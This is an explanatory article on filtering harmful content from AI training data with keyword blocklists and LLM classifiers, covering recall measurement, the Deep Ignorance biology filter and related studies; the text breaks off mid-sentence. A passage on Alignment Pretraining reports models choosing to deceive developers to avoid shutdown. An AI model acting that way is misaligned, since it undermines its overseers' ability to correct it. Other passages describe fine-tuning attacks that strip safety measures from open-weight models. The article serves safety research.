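# Filtering harmful content from datasets with keyword search and LLM classifiers

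## How a keyword stage and an LLM classifier work together

Content filtering means sorting a large body of text by some definition of harm, such as instructions for weapons, hate speech or threats. The texts come mainly from three places. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, train them on hundreds of millions of web pages and may want to remove harmful ones first. Companies that run chatbots screen users' prompts. Researchers search chat logs, the stored conversations between people and chatbots, often to collect harmful texts for study rather than to remove them.

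Having a capable LLM read every text in a large dataset is too expensive. Keyword search costs almost nothing, but a match is only weak evidence that a text is harmful. Many filters therefore start with a keyword stage, which searches every text for terms from a fixed list, called the blocklist. It passes the texts that contain any of these terms to an LLM classifier, which decides whether each one is harmful under a stated definition. Passing a text to the classifier is called escalation, and the share of texts passed on is the escalation rate. The classifier never reads the texts that the keyword stage doesn't flag, so they stay in the dataset.

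The first stage can also be a model instead of a keyword list. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a system for video platforms that receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day, in which a lightweight model picks out suspicious videos and a more expensive one examines only those. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) applied the same idea to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, using a cheap model to find objectionable replies and stronger models to check them. The cost calculation is the same whether the first stage uses a model or keywords, but keywords cost almost nothing to run and make different kinds of mistakes.

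### The keyword stage

The simplest rule flags a text on a single match. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on English-language models, describes a widely studied filter that flags any sentence containing a word from its list. A stricter rule requires more than one match. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) escalated a web page only if it contained two or more terms from a biology blocklist.

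Counting keyword matches can overstate the risk of long texts, which contain more matches by chance. A density rule corrects for this by dividing the number of matches by the length of the text. A textbook chapter with 40 matches in 4,000 words scores 10 per thousand words, while a novel with 40 matches in 100,000 words scores 0.4. However, the rule may miss one dangerous paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless document because the document's overall score is low.

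All these rules take little compute because the program splits a text into words and looks each one up in a table, which takes about as long for a list of 5,000 terms as for a list of 50. This requires no neural network or graphics processors, and a thousand machines can share the work because each text is checked independently. In the biology filter, the keyword stage cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents without using the classifier.

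People can write a blocklist by hand or derive it from data. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (2025) derived its list from 14,500 harmful prompts. The method gave high scores to words that were frequent in harmful prompts and rarer elsewhere, and it produced 550 filter words, including "bomb", "suicide", "revenge" and "shooting". Such a list can flag harmless text, since history students and bereaved parents use these words too. It can also miss harmful requests written in slang, in another language or with deliberate misspellings. Adding more words catches more of those requests but also flags more harmless text.

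### Turning a language model into a classifier

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. A developer can turn the model into a classifier by setting it up so that the next token is a verdict. There are three common ways to do this.

A written prompt consists of plain-language instructions on what to flag, followed by the text to be classified. It may include worked examples, usually between 2 and 20 according to *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023). The first draft is rarely the best, so developers run it on texts that people have already labelled, look at the errors and reword it by hand or automatically, which is called prompt revision.

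A language model first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In prompt tuning, the developer places a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the input. These vectors don't have to correspond to words. A training algorithm adjusts them using labelled examples while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Prompt revision produces text that a colleague can read and dispute, and that more or less works when pasted into another model. It also works on a model that the developer can reach only through a company's interface. Prompt tuning, despite the similar name, needs access to the model's internal computations and produces a set of numbers that no one can read and that works only with that model. But it can learn from more labelled examples than fit in a prompt. Mozes and colleagues recommend it when there are too many examples for a prompt but too few for fine-tuning.

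Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and typically takes far more labelled data than prompting does. The best-known fine-tuned models in this field are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether prompts or replies break a safety policy. *Shieldstral* (2026), a small guard model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on about 54 million samples. A fine-tuned model can still use a written prompt. Shieldstral, for example, takes its policy as a plain-language question, such as "Does this content promote violence?"

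Whichever method the developer chooses, a graded score is more useful than a bare verdict, and the usual source for it is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Suppose the model gives "yes, this is harmful" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 scattered over irrelevant tokens. Dropping the irrelevant ones gives a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Shieldstral's formula expresses the same thing through the model's raw outputs for the two tokens, z_yes and z_no:

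score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

*Granite Guardian* (2024), another guard model, first adds up the probabilities of spelling variants such as "Yes" and "yes". The developer then sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful texts through.

A classifier score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of harm. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, put the same safety question to seven image-and-text models in 15 wordings. Scores for the same input varied across wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. When the researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe inputs on one dataset, the average rate on a second dataset exceeded 5%. Guard models have a milder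 version of the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared the confidence of thirteen guard models with their accuracy and found an average gap of about 9 percentage points for the best model and about 26 for the worst. Anyone setting a threshold therefore needs labelled examples from the collection they mean to filter.

### Measuring a filter

We will use an invented collection of 1,000,000 prompts, of which 10,000 are harmful, to define the measures and test the two-stage design. The prevalence, the share of harmful texts in the data, is 1%.

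- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two: a filter with 90% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 18%.

Medical researchers developed much of the theory of tests in series. They use "sensitivity" to mean recall, and they report "specificity", which is one minus the false positive rate.

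Recall is measured only on harmful text and the false positive rate only on harmless text, so a change in prevalence alone does not affect either. Precision, however, depends heavily on prevalence. At 1% prevalence there are 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one, so even a modest false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than correctly flagged prompts.

### Two stages in series

In a series, the filter labels a text harmful only if both stages flag it. A harmful text has two chances to escape: it may contain no listed term, or it may contain one and then get past the classifier. Hence

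overall recall = keyword recall × classifier recall on escalated texts

The second factor is at most 1, so overall recall cannot exceed the recall of the keyword stage. A better classifier does not raise this limit, because the texts that the keyword search misses never reach it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about medicine, where a first test with low sensitivity limits the sensitivity of the whole sequence, however sensitive the second test is.

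In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) apply the rule to lawsuits, in which parties search company records for relevant documents. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, a software tool finds 80% of those, and human reviewers find 75% of what the tool found, the whole process finds 42%. They complain that vendors quote the software's recall and leave out the relevant documents that the keyword search had already discarded.

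For harmless texts the multiplication works in the filter's favour, since a false alarm now needs two mistakes:

overall false positive rate = keyword false positive rate × classifier false positive rate on escalated texts

The cost follows from how many texts the classifier has to read:

average cost per text = keyword cost + escalation rate × classifier cost

The escalation rate has two parts, the harmful texts that the keywords catch and the harmless ones that they flag by mistake. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formula for patients who need a second test, and it carries over directly:

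escalation rate = prevalence × keyword recall + (1 − prevalence) × keyword false positive rate

Suppose the keywords match 90% of the harmful prompts in the invented collection and 5% of the harmless ones. The keyword stage then sends the classifier 9,000 harmful and 49,500 harmless prompts, 58,500 in all. If the classifier flags 90% of the harmful prompts it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, it correctly flags 8,100 prompts and wrongly flags 4,950.

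| Invented example | Keywords alone | Classifier alone | Both in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 49,500 | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 15% | 8% | 62% |
| F1 | 26% | 15% | 70% |
| Prompts the classifier reads | 0 | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

The keyword stage cuts the classifier's bill to about a seventeenth. It also improves precision. Used alone, the classifier would flag eleven harmless prompts for every harmful one, because it would have to process all 990,000 harmless prompts. The keyword stage removes most of those before they reach the classifier. However, it also lowers recall by nine points, so the filter misses 900 more harmful prompts. That loss may be acceptable to someone gathering examples for study, though the examples will all contain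 words from the list. It could be too large for someone trying to keep dangerous instructions out of a training set.

Adding a first stage to a single classifier saves money only if the share of texts it settles exceeds the ratio of its cost to the classifier's. If the first stage costs a tenth as much as the classifier, it must settle more than a tenth of the texts. Keyword search almost always meets this condition, but a small language model used as the first stage may not. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the condition for two stages only. In a longer chain, the developer has to compare the expected cost of the whole chain with and without the added stage. According to the paper, the share can also fall after launch until the first stage costs more than it saves.

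A keyword stage also differs from most low-compute first stages because it can clear a text but not reject one. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) studies document filters in which a low-compute model scores each document. These filters can reject documents below one threshold, accept those above another, and send the rest to a model that needs more compute. A keyword match is too weak a sign of harm to reject a text, so the keyword stage sends matching texts to the LLM classifier and clears the rest. The classifier never sees the cleared texts, so it cannot correct any that were cleared wrongly.

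### Why the rates would not stay the same

The example assumes that the classifier performs as well on escalated prompts as on prompts in general. The formulas do not need this assumption if the developer measures the classifier's rates on escalated texts. Multiplying rates from a published benchmark does rely on it, and is valid only if the two stages err independently, which they probably do not here.

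The keyword stage passes on only texts that contain blocklisted words, so the classifier sees the hard harmless texts but not the easy ones, such as recipes and homework questions. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven LLMs, all since superseded, on harmless online comments. Every model wrongly flagged comments with offensive terms more often than comments without them. Still, about half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained no offensive terms, because comments without them are much more numerous. A keyword stage whose blocklist covered the offensive terms would prevent that half of the false alarms, but the classifier would still see the comments that contain those terms, which it wrongly flags at a higher rate.

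Newer guard models can do well on such texts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tests one on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. How much worse a classifier does on such texts depends on the model, so developers have to measure it.

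Harmful texts shift the rates the other way, because those that contain listed words tend to be blatant and therefore easier for a classifier to detect. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among cases the first has flagged and less sensitive among the rest.

Suppose the classifier in the invented example catches 95% of the escalated harmful prompts and wrongly flags 30% of the escalated harmless ones. Overall recall rises to 85.5%, still under the ceiling of 90%, and precision falls to about 37%, from the 62% calculated by simple multiplication. That is still more than four times the precision of the classifier alone. The loss of recall is also less serious than it first looked. If the classifier's recall over all harmful prompts is still 90%, it must be only 45% on those without listed words, so the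 classifier would have missed more than half of the harmful prompts that the keyword stage didn't pass on.

### Estimating recall from the texts that nobody flagged

Precision is easy to check by having people label a random sample of the flagged texts and count the harmful ones. Recall is harder to check because it also depends on how many harmful texts the filter missed. To estimate that number, people have to read a random sample of the texts that the keywords did not flag. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that specialists in legal document search call the share of relevant documents in such an unflagged set "elusion".

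Often the sample contains no harmful texts, but the pile may still contain some. If the true share of harmful texts in the pile is q, the chance that n random texts are all harmless is (1 − q)^n. For small q, this chance equals 5% when q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So when a sample of n texts contains no harmful ones, the missed rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

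In the invented collection, the keywords leave 941,500 prompts unflagged, and 1,000 of those are harmful, about one in 940. A reader who checks 1,000 of the unflagged prompts has roughly one chance in three of finding no harmful ones. If that happens, the rule bounds the missed rate at 0.3%, or about 2,800 of the 941,500 prompts. Because the keywords caught 9,000 harmful prompts, even this low rate means that their recall could be as low as 76%.

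Uncertainty shrinks slowly as samples get larger. The traditional sample size in legal search is 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. Here two percentage points would be almost 19,000 prompts, nearly twice the number of harmful prompts in the whole collection. That margin is a worst case, and the uncertainty is smaller for rare events, but still large. If 2,399 unflagged prompts included two harmful ones, the 95% interval for the number missed would run from about 100 to 2,800, and keyword recall could be anywhere from 76% to 99%. Grossman and Cormack say that samples of this size may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

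A sample of unflagged texts measures only the keyword stage. To estimate the recall of the whole filter, the developer also needs a sample of the texts that the keywords flagged and the classifier cleared. In the original example, there are 45,450 such prompts, and 900 of them are harmful. That rate of about 2% is roughly twenty times the rate among unflagged texts, so labeling a few hundred of these prompts should reveal many more misses than labeling the same number of unflagged ones.

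Measured recall also depends on who labels the data. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* takes its reference labels from a large LLM, which is a common way to save effort. Recall then measures agreement with that LLM, and any harmful text the LLM overlooks is not counted as missed.

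## A blocklist followed by a classifier: the Deep Ignorance filter for biology text

The biology filter whose keyword stage cleared 91.58% of its documents comes from a 2025 project by the UK government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models. O'Brien and colleagues built it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually make a model safer after pretraining, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had never read the dangerous material would be harder to adapt for harmful use.

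O'Brien and colleagues worked with a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, which they call "proxy knowledge". It is the material covered by WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. The benchmark's creators also released 24,453 research papers that contain this knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. Because the target was only a proxy, O'Brien and colleagues could describe their filter in detail, which companies that filter pretraining data for safety had not done.

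### Building the blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to write the blocklist. They prompted it to extract the technical terms from each of 15,231 of the proxy papers, and kept others aside for tuning and testing. The prompt excluded everyday words, words common to many sciences, and words made common by the COVID-19 pandemic. They then used a second prompt to have Llama check each term in isolation, and kept only those it classified as relevant to biological risk.

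Neither prompt tests whether a term separates proxy papers from the rest of biology, and a term that sounds alarming can still appear in thousands of harmless papers. The researchers therefore counted where each term occurred and dropped it if less than 40% of its occurrences were in proxy papers. They chose 40% after trying a range of cut-offs on validation documents. General biology papers outnumber proxy papers by roughly three to one, so a term equally common in both groups would score about 25% and fail. To pass, a term has to be about twice as common in proxy papers. The test is still loose, because up to 60% of a listed term's occurrences can be in harmless papers.

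The final blocklist has 6,178 terms. A random sample that the researchers published includes ordinary research vocabulary such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". Because one such word is weak evidence of harmful content, the blocklist flags a document only if it contains at least two terms. It still flagged 8.42% of the 410 million web documents collected for pretraining, or about 34.5 million.

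### Training the classifier

Llama could have judged the escalated documents itself, but that would have taken a lot of compute. The researchers instead used distillation, which means training a small classifier on a large model's labels.

The researchers wrote a prompt for Llama and revised it until it performed well on validation documents with known labels. The final version lists categories of hazardous knowledge, which the researchers keep secret. They instruct Llama to flag documents that match any category, to flag borderline cases, and to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID. Llama outputs a 1 or a 0. The paper reports no score for the final prompt, so readers cannot tell how accurate the labels are.

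Llama then labelled about 75,000 of the web documents that the blocklist had escalated, and marked only about 8,500 of them (11%) as relevant. This is a poor result for the blocklist, since nearly nine in ten of its matches on ordinary web pages were false alarms even though Llama's instructions favoured flagging.

Those labeled web pages made up less than a third of the classifier's 198,184 training documents, with 6,485 positive examples and 53,051 negative ones. The rest of the 67,517 positive examples were the 15,231 proxy papers and 45,801 rewrites of them. Hazardous knowledge on the web may not take the form of a research paper, so the researchers had a Llama model rewrite each paper as an article, a lecture and an exam. The remaining negative examples were general biology papers, rewrites of some of these, and texts on subjects such as cybersecurity, economics and law.

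The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a language model with about 400 million parameters that processes text but does not generate it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights to output the probability that a text contains proxy knowledge. It can process 8,192 tokens at once, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes a document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This avoids the weakness of density rules, but a long document has more chunks that could be wrongly flagged.

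In the main filtering run, O'Brien and colleagues used only the keyword search and this small classifier. Llama's part was over by then.

### What 98% recall means here

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of documents. The first contains WMDP papers they had not used to build the list, and rewrites of those papers. The second adds the web pages Llama had labelled.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
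|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewrites | 58.3% | 98.0% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 44.0% | 98.2% | 60.8% |

O'Brien and colleagues read these figures as a sign that the blocklist catches the vast majority of proxy documents. The second row cannot support that conclusion for web pages, because Llama labelled only pages that the blocklist had already escalated, so recall on them had to be 100%.

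The published numbers confirm this. The blocklist flagged 98.02% of the 9,782 proxy documents in the first set, which is 9,588, and 98.21% of the 10,809 in the second, which is about 10,615. The difference is 1,027, exactly the number of relevant web pages in the test set, so the blocklist flagged all of them. A similar calculation from the precision figures shows that it also flagged practically all of the 6,637 web pages that Llama classified as harmless, which is why precision fell from 58% to 44%. The web pages therefore provide information about the list's false alarms but not its misses.

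The first row is a fairer test, because the researchers built the list without looking at those papers. But the test papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. Three-quarters of the positive documents are rewrites, and the researchers prompted the model to keep all technical terminology in the article and lecture versions. A list of terms from research papers should be expected to match similar papers and close paraphrases of them. A forum post that explained the same biology in everyday words could easily get past the list, because the extraction prompt excluded such words.

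None of the labelled web pages come from the 375 million pretraining documents that the blocklist did not flag, so they cannot be used to measure recall on web text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labelling it was too hard.

The gap matters because the unflagged group is so large. If Llama's 11% holds for all the escalated pretraining documents, about 3.9 million of them are relevant. If 1% of the unflagged documents are also relevant, the blocklist missed about 3.75 million and its recall is only 51%. If the rate is 0.1%, recall is 91%. If Llama had labelled a random sample of 3,000 unflagged documents and found none relevant, the rule of three would have put recall, as measured by Llama's labels, above roughly 91% with 95% confidence. This would have added only 4% to the number of documents that Llama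 had already labelled.

O'Brien and colleagues also report that models trained on the filtered text score close to chance on some WMDP questions, which is indirect evidence that the filter removed most of what a model would need to answer them. This is better evidence than the test sets provide, because it measures the outcome the filter is meant to produce. However, the benchmark's questions and the blocklist's terms come from the same collection of papers, so the questions test the knowledge most likely to appear alongside the listed terms. A model could still learn hazardous knowledge from web pages that use other terms, and the benchmark might not detect it.

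### Two thresholds

Deep Ignorance filtered two datasets. The first was 410 million web documents for the main phase of pretraining. The second was 89 million documents for annealing, a shorter final phase with a more varied mix of scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, instruction-following examples and web pages. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents for review by the classifier.

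With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. The removed pretraining documents made up 11% of those escalated, the same share that Llama had flagged in its sample. The small classifier was therefore about as strict, at least by volume, as the large model whose labels it was trained on.

For their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105. If the scores are read as probabilities, a document is kept only if the classifier rates every chunk at least about 99% likely to be harmless. This threshold removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, a little over half of those escalated. The researchers chose it because it removed about 5% of the annealing text and they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They did not base the choice on measured precision or recall, and they published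 neither figure for ModernBERT.

With such a low threshold, the classifier fails to clear many of the harmless documents that the blocklist flagged. The researchers printed a few randomly chosen documents that the two stages together had removed, including a news report on oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Pages about the social and economic effects of the pandemic were a common source of errors. Translation exercises may have been another, because the classifier was trained only on English. The samples are too small to estimate precision, but O'Brien and colleagues think the false positive rate is probably high.

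A threshold of 0.5 might have been enough. The researchers trained and released a model with that setting but left it out of their tests. It would have been the most informative comparison, since that threshold removes only a ninth as much pretraining text as the blocklist alone.

### What the second stage adds

To compare the designs, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion tokens of annealing text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they either removed every document flagged by the blocklist alone or applied the blocklist followed by the classifier at the 0.0105 threshold.

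Deep Ignorance measured proxy knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio, because a model can score 46% on the original by always picking the longest answer. The multiple-choice version leaves out 405 questions that three other models could all answer correctly from the answer options alone. In the second version, called cloze, the model is not shown the options together, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions, and lower scores are better. The general benchmarks are MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, PIQA and HellaSwag, which test common sense, and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

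| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Proxy, multiple choice | Proxy, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
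| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% | 56.2% |

Every filter reduced proxy knowledge by a similar amount. The average of the two tests fell from about 40% to 30–31%. Cloze scores dropped to around chance, but multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above it, so the models either kept some of the knowledge or learned to exploit patterns in the options.

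Filtering both the pretraining and annealing text with the blocklist alone gave the lowest average for proxy knowledge, but the model lost 1.7 points on MMLU. Adding the classifier for the annealing text restored almost all of that loss and raised the proxy average by only half a point. Adding it for the pretraining text as well brought no further gain. This pattern is plausible because scientific papers make up nearly a quarter of the annealing tokens, and a crude biology blocklist does more damage to text that contains more science.

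Even the gain in annealing is less certain than the general average suggests. Most of it comes from LAMBADA, which is unstable here. The paper reports the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. Without LAMBADA, adding the classifier for annealing improves the general average by 0.9 points instead of 2.4. Each row is also a single training run, so chance differences between runs could account for part of a gap this small. The researchers also replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science steady, so the models differ in their replacement text as well as in how much text the filter removed.

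The small losses surprised O'Brien and colleagues. They wrote in a summary for general readers that discarding almost a tenth of the data had done so little harm that they now consider underfiltering more common than overfiltering. That conclusion depends on what the benchmarks cover. Losing medical literature would hardly change scores on common-sense questions, and the removed documents include abstracts on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B and a summary of research on lung transplants. Someone training a model for doctors would have more reason to use the second stage than these averages suggest.

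### The cost and where it falls

Running the full two-stage filter on both bodies of text took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The breakdown below converts O'Brien and colleagues' published operation counts into shares of training compute.

| Step | Share of training compute |
|---|---|
| Rewriting papers as articles, lectures and exams | 0.42% |
| Distillation from Llama | 0.14% |
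| Training ModernBERT | 0.02% |
| Classifying escalated pretraining documents | 0.22% |
| Classifying escalated annealing documents | 0.02% |

Preparing the classifier, which a developer does once, accounted for about 70% of the total. Preparation and classification would both take a smaller share of a larger model's budget, because a larger model needs more compute to train on each document.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much compute each part of the design saved. If distillation consisted mainly of labelling 75,000 documents, running Llama on all 34.5 million escalated pretraining documents would have taken about two-thirds as much compute as training the model, and running it on all 410 million would have taken nearly eight times the training compute. Running ModernBERT on every pretraining document would have taken about 2.6% of the training compute, and probably less,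 since documents with two or more listed terms are likely to be longer than average.

Distillation therefore saved far more compute than the blocklist did. With a classifier this small, the keyword stage saves at most about 2.4% of the training compute, and it limits the filter's recall because harmful documents that the keywords miss never reach the classifier. A developer who worried about missed documents could drop the keyword stage, and the filter would still use little compute. But the classifier would then have to process hundreds of millions more documents that are easy to recognize as harmless, and at a threshold as low as 0.0105, even a small error rate would remove a lot of good text.

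Filtering took nearly a fifth as much processor time as training one model. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours, while training took about 15,600. This proportion is higher than the 0.83% figure, which is based on arithmetic operations and excludes the keyword search and any time the graphics processors spent idle.

### How well the filtering lasts

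The filter was meant to make models resist later fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models regained some knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers tried circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activations when a hazardous topic comes up. It failed after a small amount of the same fine-tuning, and also after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models' proxy knowledge.

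The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computing power required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. The result is also limited evidence about the two-stage design, because in both filters they compared in these attacks, the blocklist alone filtered the pretraining text and the classifier reviewed only annealing documents, if any. The resistance may come mainly from removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents without classifier review.

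For the 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues added an attack that fine-tuned models on 80,000 documents the filter had removed from the annealing data, choosing those with the highest classifier scores. For the same number of tokens, this restored less proxy knowledge than fine-tuning on the expert-selected papers did, and the gap was especially large on the cloze test. The researchers expect the difference to shrink if an attacker could use everything the filter had removed.

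Filtering offers little protection when someone supplies the information in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about paper abstracts. When they put the relevant abstract before each question, the filtered models scored almost as well as the unfiltered model. A model that can search the web could find such material by itself.

Later work has mostly accepted filtering as a strong starting point and tried to improve on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a corpus with medical text filtered out, and periodically adjusted the weights during pretraining to make the models worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. They too found that filtering resists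 fine-tuning better than attempts to remove knowledge after pretraining, but the large gain from suppression suggests that filtering alone leaves a model fairly easy to retrain.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models. It adds that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which capabilities, or how to identify those texts reliably at scale. The missing recall figure in Deep Ignorance is an example of the difficulty in identifying them.

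Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, also filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had established how well such filtering withstands fine-tuning, or whether the results from language models apply to biological models.

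### A blocklist used alone

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested a small model that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

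Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to study whether training on them makes a model more likely to behave that way. The project shares a researcher, Kyle O'Brien, with Deep Ignorance, and its baseline starts from the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. For the filtered comparison, Tice and colleagues needed a training set with almost no discussion of AI.

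Tice and colleagues wrote the blocklist by hand, with 685 terms in nine categories. Any one of 221 terms is enough to remove a document. These include the names of fictional AI villains such as HAL 9000, AI companies and AI safety organisations, as well as technical terms such as "RLHF", a training method based on human feedback. The other terms remove a document only if it contains both a word for an intelligent machine or being, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "evil". They call this rule "two-stage", but both parts are keyword searches and no classifier is applied afterwards.

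The combination rule is more selective than a single list, but the two words can appear anywhere in the document, even if they are unrelated. For example, a review of a robot vacuum cleaner that warns of a dangerous staircase would match. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the documents for the later phase, and the researchers removed all the flagged documents. Many of them were about science, software, ecology or the military.

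Tice and colleagues chose recall over precision. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI systems or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people, and designed the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The 100% recall was a target they met on these same documents, so it does not estimate how much of such text the list would catch in the full dataset. They drew the labelled documents mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety, where familiar names and jargon are especially common.

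For the researchers' experiment, removing harmless pages by mistake mattered less than failing to remove text about AI. If much of that text had remained, the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models would have been less clear. Losing some harmless pages did little damage. After further training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. The researchers still consider the method probably unsuitable for production training runs. They suggest adding more stages, as in Deep Ignorance, or using fine-tuned classifiers, as Anthropic did to filter weapons information.

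The filter did change the model's behaviour. The researchers gave their models scenarios with a safe option and a harmful one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down. The unfiltered model chose the harmful option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. This is some evidence that filtering can affect a model's tendencies, although the test consists of simple two-way choices. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well worked much better. When Tice and colleagues added these to the unfiltered data, at about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. Filtering the data as well made little further difference, and the benefit had almost disappeared after the later stages of training. A more precise filter would have spared more harmless pages, but the researchers concluded that they did not need one for this purpose.

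## Six classifiers compared: Anthropic's filter for weapons information

The fine-tuned classifiers that Tice and colleagues suggest as an alternative to their blocklist come from an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining text. They built six classifiers and scored five of them on a synthetic test set. They then trained models from scratch to see which filters reduced the models' knowledge of these weapons, and found that adding the classifier with the best test score made the filter worse.

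### The six methods

Two of the methods rely on a "constitution", a written set of rules on what counts as harmful. For one, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on labelled harmful and harmless text. For the other, they prompted a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the rules and told it to flag violations. They also tried a second prompt that covered a different aspect of CBRN weapons.

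Two more methods compare how well a pair of models predicts a document. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower means better prediction. A "canary" model that specialises in weapons text should predict such text better than an ordinary model does. The comparison can be written as

score = log(perplexity under the ordinary model) − log(perplexity under the canary)

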